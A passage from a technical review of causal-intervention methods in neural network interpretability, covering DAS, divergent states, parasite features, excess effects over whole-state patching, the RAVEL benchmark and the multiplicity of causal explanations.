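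### Training and evaluation

Wu and colleagues also argue that the cases in real models come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets about 92% right. By the usual IIA standard, this counts as failing to find the variable. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got an IIA of about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, so the two groups agree about the measurements.

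They distrust the logit measure because it can show a large effect when the probabilities barely change. If a swap lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025, with "John" making up the rest, it halves the logit difference. But GPT-2's preference was much stronger in this experiment. For a sentence with the average difference of 3.3, a fall of 46.7% means that "Mary" goes from 27 times as likely as "John" to about 6 times. Makelov and colleagues add that a single component rarely determines an answer, but three with this much influence would. The direction clearly affects the model, but an experimenter who required a high IIA would not have claimed that it encodes name order.

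Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction can pass this test by making the model repeat the source's answer, which is weak evidence of how the model represents the locations of landmarks. In the shorter conference version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when the direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and this version, which says that a swap can "fabricate" a variable.

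Better training and a stricter measure would therefore have prevented some of the mistakes, but not the one in the three-neuron network, where the false direction has a perfect score and works for every input.

### States that the network never reaches by itself

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study the more general problem of *divergence*, in which an intervention puts a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. In ordinary runs of the three-neuron network, h₁ and h₃ are always equal and h₂ is always zero, so both successful swaps produce divergent states. The swap of h₃ ends 2.1 units from the nearest ordinary state, compared with 1.8 for the swap along the false direction, so the size of the divergence doesn't show which swap is misleading.

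Some divergence is almost unavoidable. If the ordinary states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, copying the first neuron's value from the state (1, 0) into the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that a convex set of states avoids this problem only if it is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes. They also measured divergence in three common methods, including Boundless DAS on the task about price ranges. In each case, the difference between altered and ordinary states was larger than the difference between two sets of ordinary states.

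Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. It can also be harmless when the later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, because an unusual combination of values then has the same effect as a familiar one. *Pernicious* divergence uses a pathway that is idle in ordinary runs. Their example is a network that receives four activations, a, b, c and d, and has three neurons:

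n₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
n₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)
n₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the neurons' sum is above zero and "B" otherwise. It has four ordinary states. (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) lead to "A", while (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) lead to "B". The third neuron is zero in all four. An experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the two averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the answer to "A" in both cases:

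| Original B state | State after the intervention | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the answer comes entirely from a neuron that is never active in ordinary runs, so the experimenter can't learn from it how the network normally recognises an A. Grant and colleagues also extend the example so that the extra activity has no visible effect in some contexts but produces a third answer, "C", in others. A test limited to the first set of contexts would miss the change.

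As a remedy, they add a term to the DAS training objective. If a swap should give one variable the value u and another the value w, the new term penalises the distance between the swapped state and the average of ordinary states with those values. In the three-neuron network, this would favour the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2. Swapping along it turns (2, 0, 2) into (5, 0, 5), which is the network's ordinary state for an input of 5. This direction has no dormant part, though it does have a disconnected part, which Wu and colleagues say good directions may have.

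On the price task, giving the new term a small weight reduced divergence in Boundless DAS without lowering its IIA. Grant and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the new term on a small artificial classifier with ten classes. Divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. Directions learned with the new term also worked better on classes left out of training, which is some evidence that staying close to ordinary states helps a direction to generalise. But the new term reduces harmless divergence along with the pernicious kind, and a swap that moves the state only slightly can still use an idle pathway. Grant and colleagues have no general method for identifying the pernicious cases.

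They recommend that researchers report any divergence that later layers might respond to and test their interventions in different contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) follows this advice and reports that its interventions moved states by at most 0.6 of the usual variation between prompts. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead chooses subspaces whose activations depend on one another as little as possible, rather than training them to change the output. Swapping one of these subspaces is less likely to create an unusual combination.

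### How often swaps use idle pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built idle pathways into four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways do nothing on any test sentence but can become active if an intervention pushes the model outside its ordinary range. Liu and Chen could switch them off to check whether a successful swap had depended on them.

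DAS often depended on added pathways. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", added pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their ordinary range supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful swaps. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B, the newest of the four models. DAS will evidently use an idle pathway if that is easier than using the model's own mechanism. All these swaps were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS. Swapping there avoids false directions of the MLP type, but it can still activate idle neurons in later layers.

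Liu and Chen tested unmodified models by forcing later MLP neurons to stay within their ordinary ranges and checking how much of each swap's effect disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful swaps by standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside those ranges. In the models with added pathways, the same check detected 80% to 94% of the misleading swaps that pushed individual neurons out of range. It detected at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, so pathways of this second type could be common without anyone having noticed.

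Distance from ordinary states was a poor guide here too. On the "he" and "she" task, swaps that succeeded through an added pathway tended to be closer to ordinary states than the other successful swaps. Penalising unusual activity in later layers worked better. In GPT-2, it reduced the share of successful swaps that depended on added pathways from over 98% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carried the real signal, the penalty did not prevent false successes.

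### What counts as the network's own variable

Experiments can settle part of the dispute, such as how often swaps in ordinary models depend on idle pathways. They could also test another explanation of the GPT-2 result. The MLP might contain two directions that both carry name order and whose effects normally cancel, so that swapping one direction stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues admit this is possible but think it unlikely, partly because a random MLP behaves the same way. If the two effects failed to cancel on some ordinary sentences, that would be good evidence that the MLP does use name order.

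The remaining disagreement is about what it means for a variable to belong to a network. Even if everyone agreed that a swap works only through a pathway that is idle on every ordinary input, Wu and colleagues could still say the swap had revealed something real about the network's causal structure. Makelov and colleagues would reply that it had not revealed how the network performs the task. Grant and colleagues think the harm depends on what the experimenter claims, so they avoid a general verdict. An idle pathway is no objection if the experimenter claims only that a direction can control the output.

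Someone who says that a network encodes a content separately usually means that the content helps explain what the network does when nobody intervenes, and an idle pathway can't do that. This requirement favours Makelov and colleagues in the case of GPT-2, where the residual stream bypasses the MLP and the MLP's own output hardly depends on name order. It doesn't settle the case of the three-neuron network, because the claim that h₃ carries the input there assumes that individual neurons are the network's real parts, and the main reason for using DAS is that they often are not. Makelov and colleagues take a middle position, in which an experimenter may rotate activations within a component but should not mix activations from different components, on the grounds that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs.

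In GPT-2, the mistake would be about where a content is encoded, since both groups agree that the residual stream encodes name order. A swap can also make a network seem to use information that it ignores. The small network that compares its inputs ignores their order, because later layers use only h₁ + h₂. But if an experimenter copies just h₁ from a run on 3 and 5 into a run on 5 and 3, both neurons are zero and the network behaves as if the inputs matched. The axis of h₁ lies halfway between the difference of the two neurons, which is disconnected, and their sum, which is the same in both runs and so is dormant for this pair. An experimenter who tested only inputs two units apart might conclude that h₁ encodes the order and that the network uses it. A check for divergence would not catch the mistake, because both neurons are also zero whenever the inputs really match.

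## Whether a learned direction can combine unrelated features or exaggerate an effect

Two papers from November 2026 describe how a swap that uses linear maps can mislead even when it uses no idle pathway. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues) reports maps that connect two features the network keeps apart. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz) reports single directions that change the output more than copying the network's entire state does.

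### A neuron for gender that seems to control the verb

Suppose a language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are", and a single direction in one of its layers controls the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine giving that layer an extra neuron that records the subject's gender (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and has no connections to later layers. The enlarged model gives the same output as the original on every input, so gender has no influence on its verbs.

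Now put some numbers on the other direction. Suppose singular subjects put the state at −1 along it, and the model writes "is" below −0.5 and "are" above 0.5. With gender first, "the man" gives the state (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). A linear map can measure the difference between source and base along one line and then move the base along another. Let it measure gender, and move the state by (1, 1) for each unit of difference. Swapping from "the woman" into "the man" gives

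(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". An experimenter could conclude that the model has a variable that links feminine subjects to plural verbs.

The researchers call this a *parasite feature*. It combines a *discriminative direction*, along which a gap separates two kinds of input, with a *steering direction*, along which a large enough push determines the output. Unlike the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' example, this steering direction is active in ordinary runs, because plural subjects move the state along it. A check for unusual states would miss the parasite feature, because the swap ends at (1, 1), the same state "the women" would give.

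Their theorem shows that a linear map can build such a feature whenever three conditions hold. There must be a discriminative direction, and there must be a steering direction that isn't the same line. Swaps between different kinds of input must also push the state past the tipping point, while swaps between inputs of the same kind must not. Suppose that subjects of the same gender differ by at most 0.2 on the gender neuron. The map above then moves the state along the steering direction by at most 0.2 within a gender and at least 1.8 between genders, and getting from −1 to 0.5 takes a move of 1.5. The conditions don't require the model to connect the two directions.

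A rotation has less freedom because it moves the state along the same line on which it measures the difference. With the direction halfway between the two axes, the swap takes "the man" only to (0, 0), where neither verb is clearly more likely. If the gender neuron had values of −2 and 2, the swap would reach (0, 1) and succeed. The researchers prove a second theorem for rotations, but it has a stricter condition. The gap between the two kinds of input must be large compared with the distances along the steering direction.

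The proofs also rely on the model's ordinary answers agreeing with the algorithm. In this example, the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter", but the algorithm predicts "are". A swap between two women leaves that mismatch in place, so even if every other swap worked, only three quarters of randomly chosen swaps would agree with the algorithm. The interventionist criterion also covers ordinary runs, so it would reject this algorithm. A parasite feature is a bigger threat when the model already gives the right answers.

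### False agreement in real models

To look for parasite features in real models, the researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole layer, stretches the plane formed by two of the new coordinates, and then swaps one coordinate of that plane. The stretching allows the swap to measure along one line and move along another.

They trained such maps on Pythia-1B with 400 pairs of sentences, to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. When both subjects in a pair had the same gender, they trained the maps to leave the output unchanged, so the experiment tested whether a map could link gender to the verb, not whether the model followed the whole algorithm. On 50 new pairs, the maps had strong effects in many layers, while plain rotations had weaker effects.

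The difference between the two kinds of map varied across models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap with the more flexible map made the target verb form about 17 times as likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the increase was about 12 times with the more flexible map and about 13 times with the best rotation. Rotations may have found parasite features of their own in GPT-2 Medium, but the researchers leave the question open.

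Testing on new inputs did not reveal the problem with these maps. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had to classify reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. A map learned to change the answer according to whether the subject was a kind of food or a kind of entertainment, which should make no difference. It made the target answer 37 times as likely relative to the other, even though none of the test nouns and adjectives had appeared in training. Llama represents food and entertainment differently and has a direction for sentiment, so a map that connects that difference to that direction will also work on new words.

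### The carry in Llama-3.1-8B

Mueller and colleagues proposed that language models add by carrying the one, which is a more plausible hypothesis than gender controlling verb number. For example, if the base asks for 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source asks for 18 + 11, which has none, copying only the carry from source to base should change Llama's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations do not isolate the carry well, but with the extra linear step and 34,400 training pairs, Sutter, Yao and colleagues got the swap to work at layer 20, a result that an experimenter who ran no further tests would have reported as finding the carry.

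They then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. Llama surely does not use the carry to add 3, so the map's success with 10 is almost no evidence that Llama uses the carry to add 10. The control tasks in *CausalGym* work in a similar way.

In the *landscape test*, the experimenter examines how such a map works by picking points all over the learned plane. For each point, they move the state of a random test problem there and record how the answer changes. If the plane encodes the carry, then moving a problem without a carry to where problems with a carry normally lie should add 10 to the answer. In Llama, this move did not change the answer. The two kinds of problem were separated along one diagonal, but both lay in a central region where the answer stayed the same. The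 answer changed by 10 only when the state moved far enough along the other diagonal.

For comparison, the researchers ran the test on ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B. Singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

The researchers treat the right angle between the two diagonals as some evidence, but the positions of the problems are better evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle between the way an input changes the state and the direction that the output responds to. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was about 80 degrees in the last state before the output. A nearly right angle is therefore normal even for differences that determine the answer. It is much harder to explain why a plane that encodes the carry would have no effect when the state takes a value that normally goes with the other carry.

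### Removing the plane

The researchers also removed the learned plane from Llama's state and let the run continue. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random planes from the same layer, accuracy averaged 99.12% (± 0.13). Since 45% of pairs of final digits produce a carry, a model that depended on the plane for the carry should have made many more mistakes.

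Removal can understate how much a model uses something, though, because other parts may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that removing single attention heads led to similar compensation across several families of models. This compensation varied greatly between prompts. It was usually incomplete but sometimes more than made up for the loss.

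Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair comes from components that already oppose the model's verdict in ordinary runs. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 changed their contribution in proportion to that signal, and 52 of these opposed it. When an experimenter removes the signal, these *counterweights* stop opposing the verdict, so the model seems to have repaired itself even though it hasn't adjusted to the intervention.

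Compensation of this kind doesn't usually hide a loss completely. When Ahmad and colleagues reversed the signal in the main neurons, the models still lost 53% to 57% of their preference for the right verdict, despite the compensation. Compensation is therefore unlikely to hide nearly all of Llama's dependence on the plane, but no experiment has ruled it out. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because Llama could become much less confident and still give the right answer.

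Together, the tests are good evidence that Llama does not encode a carry in this particular plane, though it could still encode one in some other way. The result also suggests that when rotations fail, a researcher who concludes that the content must have a more complicated encoding, and tries a slightly more flexible map, may get a high score without having found the content.

### How a part can have more effect than the whole

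In the gender example, copying the whole state from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, −1), and the verb stays "is". The parasite map changes the verb only because it copies just part of the source's state. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that something similar happens in ordinary applications of DAS, including searches for contents the model actually uses.

The baseline is whole-state patching, which involves no learning. In published results, a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state, so the whole-state effect is not an upper limit on the effect of patching part of it.

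Suppose the source input changes a layer's state by Δ, and let w list how strongly the output responds to each activation. For small changes, moving the state by v changes the output by about w · v, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. This *first-order* approximation ignores any curvature in the network's response. It implies that if an experimenter divides Δ into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of Δ, so one part can have a larger effect than Δ only if the rest has a negative effect.

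In a two-neuron layer with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the input changes only the first neuron, but later layers respond equally to both.

| What the experimenter copies | Change in the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| the whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| the part along the direction halfway between Δ and w | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| the rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction moves the second neuron by 0.354, although the source input doesn't change that neuron. Copying the rest of the state too would move it back. Copying only the direction therefore has a larger effect, but it doesn't isolate the content any better. The direction (1, 0) contains the whole change, and its effect is exactly 1.

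If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest effect that any single direction can have, relative to the whole state, is

½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

This gives 1.207 for the 45 degrees in the example and about 3.4 for 80 degrees. At a right angle, the whole state has no effect but the halfway direction still does, which is the form of Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

### Changing only the training objective

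DAS usually trains its direction with *cross-entropy*, an error measure that falls as the desired answer becomes more probable and reaches zero only when that probability is 1. Training therefore favours directions with larger effects, even when the model already gives the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this explains the excess by changing only the objective.

They began with the last state before the output. Every route from input to answer passes through this state, so copying it whole has the same effect as replacing the entire input. They measured effects by the logarithm of the ratio of the source answer's probability to the base answer's. In 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, there were 1,124 combinations of task and model in which some direction could exceed the whole state's effect. DAS with cross-entropy found a direction that did in 1,096 of them, and the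 median effect for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole state. They then trained from the same initial directions but penalised effects either larger or smaller than the whole state's. The median effect was then within 3% of the whole state's.

In earlier layers of six small models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested, where a place is one region of the sentence, often a single word, in one layer. At 4,300 places, it had an effect although whole-state patching had no detectable effect, even when a second region of the same layer was also patched. Most of these unexplained effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

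Much of the excess in earlier layers comes from attention. Patching along a learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched word than copying the word's whole state does. Holding attention at its values from the base run removed 58% of the total excess, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

Training DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching at each place removed most of the excess there too. This doesn't prove that the new directions are correct, because they were trained to produce an effect of exactly that size. The result for the *difference of means*, the direction from the average state for one kind of input to the average for the other, is more informative because this direction isn't trained to change the output. Its effects were also close to those of whole-state patching on the tasks where the comparison made sense.

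### Rereading CausalGym

At every model size in *CausalGym*, DAS's median score was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's tests in six models and compared the two methods at the places where DAS scored highest. Almost all of DAS's lead came from producing larger effects than whole-state patching at the same places, not from choosing better places.

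They also found an error in the released code, which mixed up the token positions of the base and source sentences in 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected it and reran those tasks on five models. The difference-of-means score rose from 58–78% to 96–98% of the whole-state score, and the linear-probe score rose to a similar level. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. The error therefore accounts for some of DAS's published lead over these simpler methods, but not for its lead over the whole state.

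Whole-state patching supports one of the benchmark's conclusions about how models work. In a sentence such as "No farmer that contacted the guard has caught", the first word makes "any" a likely continuation, whereas "The" would favour "some". Arora and colleagues concluded that Pythia-1B passes this information from "No" to "that", then to "has", and finally to the main verb. But DAS also had a strong effect at "No" in layers 6 to 8, after the model had already moved the information to later words. The effect was larger than that of replacing the entire sentence, while whole-state patching there had at most 6% of that effect.

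### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who reports a learned effect compare it with whole-state patching:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and use whichever setting gives the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this one. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as extra evidence about the place.
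3. If the whole state has no detectable effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

They also advise holding attention fixed to see how much of the learned effect depends on it. This check takes at most five runs of the model for each test pair. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the sentence "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", with a source input that has negative words in place of the positive ones. An effect of 1 equals the effect of replacing the entire input.

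| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | no excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | mostly excess |
| last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | mostly excess |
| "I", layer 16 | at most 0.0004 | 0.048 | no evidence that the model uses this place |

The check only compares the sizes of effects, so a false direction can pass it. In Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network, the false direction has exactly the same effect as copying the whole hidden layer. By contrast, the direction for name order that they accepted as genuine in GPT-2 has a larger effect than copying the whole state. That direction still marks a place the model uses, but its larger effect is no reason to think it isolates name order better than the whole state does.

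### When a part should beat the whole

Whole-state patching is a fair reference when the algorithm predicts that a successful swap will produce the source's own answer. This was true of the tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, but not of the best tests for separate contents. In the puzzle about pairs, for example, the correct answer after swapping B₁ alone can be one that the network gives to neither input, which copying a whole layer can't produce. A direction that does better than whole-state patching on such a swap meets the criterion, because it has changed one content without changing the other.

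Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes tests of this kind. One measures whether an experimenter can change the continent that Llama associates with a city without changing its country or language. DAS reached 83% at its best layer, compared with 62% for copying the whole state, which tends to change all three. Unlike the lead in *CausalGym*, this lead is evidence that the contents are separate. The three-step check therefore doesn't undermine the strongest evidence for separate contents, but it can't confirm it either. Copying Llama's whole state brings the source's digits along with its carry, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the carry is separate.

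An excess effect is also compatible with a perfect IIA, because IIA does not measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer. DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in only about half of the cases where it had an excess effect in the last state before the output. The criterion could also require that a swap have no more effect than the network itself would produce, but Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open how to build this into the theory of causal abstraction. For separate contents, this requirement would need a reference other than the whole state, since there may be no ordinary input that produces the required combination.

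### How common such cases are

Excess effects are clearly common when researchers train single directions with cross-entropy, at least in the base models that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested. It is much less clear how often parasite features are mistaken for real variables. The carry is the only parasite feature so far that matched a serious hypothesis, and researchers found it with a map that was more flexible than a rotation.

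Researchers could find out directly by repeating a large sample of published DAS results with the original maps. For each learned subspace, they could run the landscape and removal tests, and train the same kind of map to produce an unrelated change, as with the carry and the numbers from 1 to 9. They should choose the sample before seeing any results, and include plain rotations in models of several sizes, because results from GPT-2 Medium suggest that rotations may not always be safe.

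They would also need to know how often the tests are wrong. They could measure this on networks with known encodings, as they could for the choice of maps, if some of those networks contained only a discriminative direction and a steering direction that the network never connects. Without those error rates, a count of failures among published results would mix parasite features with genuine variables that wrongly failed the tests.

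## Whether the intervention picks out one content rather than another

Suppose a swap makes a language model answer that Paris is in Japan. If the model also answers that Parisians speak Japanese, the swap may have replaced Paris with another city instead of changing only Paris's country. Even if only the country changes, the result doesn't support a separate encoding of the country if another description of the network explains it equally well.

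### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for measuring how selective interventions are. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To test a subspace for the continent, an experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and copies in the subspace's value from a run on "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak", and here the answer should still be "French". The benchmark turns these two requirements into scores:

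Cause = share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute
Iso = share of swaps after which the model keeps the base's value for another attribute, averaged over the other attributes
Disentangle = ½ × (Cause + Iso)

An invented example with three attributes shows why Cause is not enough. The target is the country:

| What the subspace holds | Country changes (Cause) | Language stays | Continent stays | Iso | Disentangle |
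|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nearly everything about the city | 95% | 10% | 20% | 15% | 55% |
| mostly the country | 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| nothing | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An experimenter who looked only at Cause would choose the first subspace, which is little better than copying the whole city. For reference, an intervention that does nothing (last row) scores 50% if the model answers every question correctly to begin with.

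The choice of cities matters too. Paris and Brussels are both in Europe, so swapping one for the other can't show whether the intervention also changed the encoded continent.

### Which attributes come apart

Huang and colleagues applied several methods to Llama-2-7B, at the last token of the entity's name. They tested each method on entities it had not been trained on, and separately on new prompts about familiar entities. These are the Disentangle scores at the best layer, averaged over all the attributes:

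| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Learned selection of neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained for isolation as well | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Ordinary DAS is trained only to change the target attribute. Training for the version in the last row also penalizes swaps that change other attributes. This version scored highest, but only 10 to 16 points above the 50% that an intervention with no effect would get. Copying the whole state scored below 50%, which means it disturbed other attributes more often than it changed the target correctly.

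Larger subspaces generally had higher Cause and lower Iso. A subspace large enough to hold all the information about the country is probably large enough to hold other information too. For the country, the best method's Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so whether Llama encodes the country separately depends on the layer.

The averages hide large differences between attributes. With ordinary DAS, swapping the subspace for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Training for isolation mostly removed this side effect. But no supervised method, whatever its training objective, could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. These failures are informative because the training rewarded separation, but they show only that the methods didn't find separate flat subspaces at one token. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may spread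 an attribute over several tokens or layers.

A low Iso can also occur when a model encodes two attributes separately but computes one from the other. If a model works out a city's language from its country, changing the country should also change the language, just as Henry loses several beliefs when he forgets that he unplugged the phone. But swapping the language should then leave the country unchanged. In Llama, the subspace that DAS learned for either attribute also affected the other, which fits a shared encoding better. Dependence is even less likely to explain the result for latitude and longitude, since neither determines the other. They may be hard to separate because both answers are numbers of the same kind.

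Mueller and colleagues included RAVEL in their benchmark and stated its assumption as an algorithm that looks up each attribute of the city separately, then selects the one the question asks for. The algorithm therefore predicts that changing only the country can place Paris in Japan while leaving it in Europe. In Gemma-2-2B, copying the whole state at either of two token positions matched the algorithm's predictions for the country no more than about half the time at any layer. DAS matched them much more often at layers 18 and 19.

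Researchers continue to use both benchmarks. *HyperDAS* (2025) uses RAVEL to evaluate a method that aims to automate the search through layers and tokens. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a community competition on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, in which methods that used non-linear functions during training located variables substantially better. Flexible maps can score well even on random networks, so these gains need the usual controls before they count as evidence of separate contents.

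### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a perfectly selective swap may fit more than one description of what it changed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the descriptions that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute *exclusive or*, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

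There are many ways to compute this function. One algorithm uses the variables

P = 1 if at least one input is 1
Q = 1 if the inputs are not both 1

and answers 1 when P and Q are both 1. Another uses

R = 1 if only the first input is 1
S = 1 if only the second input is 1

and answers 1 when either R or S is 1. With three levels of "and", "or" and "not", Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such algorithms.

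They tested two algorithms on the trained network, trying every group of neurons as the possible location of each variable and every way of assigning the activations to 0 or 1. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, not counting those already covered by a broader match. Each algorithm matched the network perfectly in several places.

They also worked in the opposite direction, by first finding 85 parts of the network that could each do the task without the rest. On average, the neurons in each part had 536 consistent readings as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 readings.

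The matches used ordinary groups of neurons, not the contrived recodings that make any algorithm fit any network, so restricting the alignment map does not guarantee a unique answer. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one perfect match.

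However, the count overstates the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they give the same algorithm and differ only in where they locate it. A network may well compute a value in one layer and pass it to the next, in which case both locations are correct. The task is also easy to fit, because apart from some added noise the network has only four possible inputs, which give sixteen combinations of base and source. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model has vastly more inputs and tasks, which may rule out many alternatives, but nobody has shown that they leave only one.

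### Choosing the intervention on which rivals disagree

When two descriptions both fit, the natural next step is to find a case where they predict different things. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. It starts with a list of candidate descriptions, runs the least resource-intensive intervention on which they disagree, drops every candidate that predicted the result wrongly, and repeats. It stops when no allowed intervention can separate the remaining candidates, which may still differ in ways these interventions can't reveal.

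They tried it on networks that process images of three handwritten digits, each in red or green ink. If the first digit is below 5, the network has to determine whether the second is 5 or more. Otherwise it has to determine this for the third. Each digit has its own unit in the network, with the value 0 or 1. In all the images that the experimenters observe at first, digits of 5 or more are red and lower ones are green. A unit might therefore respond to the digit's shape, to its colour, only to both together, or to either. With four possibilities for each of three digits, there are 64 combinations, and the experimenters cannot distinguish them however many images of this kind they observe.

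An experimenter can distinguish between descriptions of what a network reads by recolouring a digit or replacing it with one of the other size. The procedure never needed more than six edits before the remaining descriptions agreed on every edit that changes up to two things. Six is the theoretical minimum, since six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64 possibilities. In all 53,496 runs where the true description was among the 64, the final prediction was right. Networks whose training images always had matching colours were 100% accurate on such images, but the intended description, in which they read shapes, gave the wrong prediction for 52% of the edits.

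The guarantee holds only if the correct description is among the candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues also built ten networks in which the first digit's unit indicates the digit's size, but the output does not use that unit and gets the information by another route. When the experimenter could set the units directly, the procedure still ended in agreement every time, but always on a wrong description. In all 64 candidates the output uses the unit, so the procedure never tested whether it does. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 93% of these errors. An experimenter therefore needs some tests that were not chosen to separate the existing candidates.

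Khanzadeh and colleagues worked with networks that have exactly one known unit for each digit. In a language model, the experimenter would first have to find each variable, and every possible location would add to the list of candidates.

Another approach compares networks without writing down any algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They made 100 variants of each and measured how well a linear map could turn one network's hidden states into another's. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Networks with nearly the same outputs can therefore differ clearly inside when they use different algorithms.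 However, all the variants of an algorithm came from one hand-coded original, and independently trained networks might look less alike even when they use the same algorithm.

### Recodings that keep each content in its own block

Some of the alternatives are the same content described in different coordinates. If a content occupies a plane, choosing different axes within the plane doesn't change the plane. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* proves a precise version of this for *blocks*, groups of coordinates that each carry one high-level variable. A recoding preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it recodes each block separately, apart from possibly rearranging the coordinates afterwards. If it does rearrange them, the experimenter has to keep track of where each block went.

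A recoding that mixes blocks may still give the right predictions, but at a cost. Take two blocks with one binary coordinate each, x₁ and x₂, and let the new coordinates be

y₁ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0
y₂ = x₂

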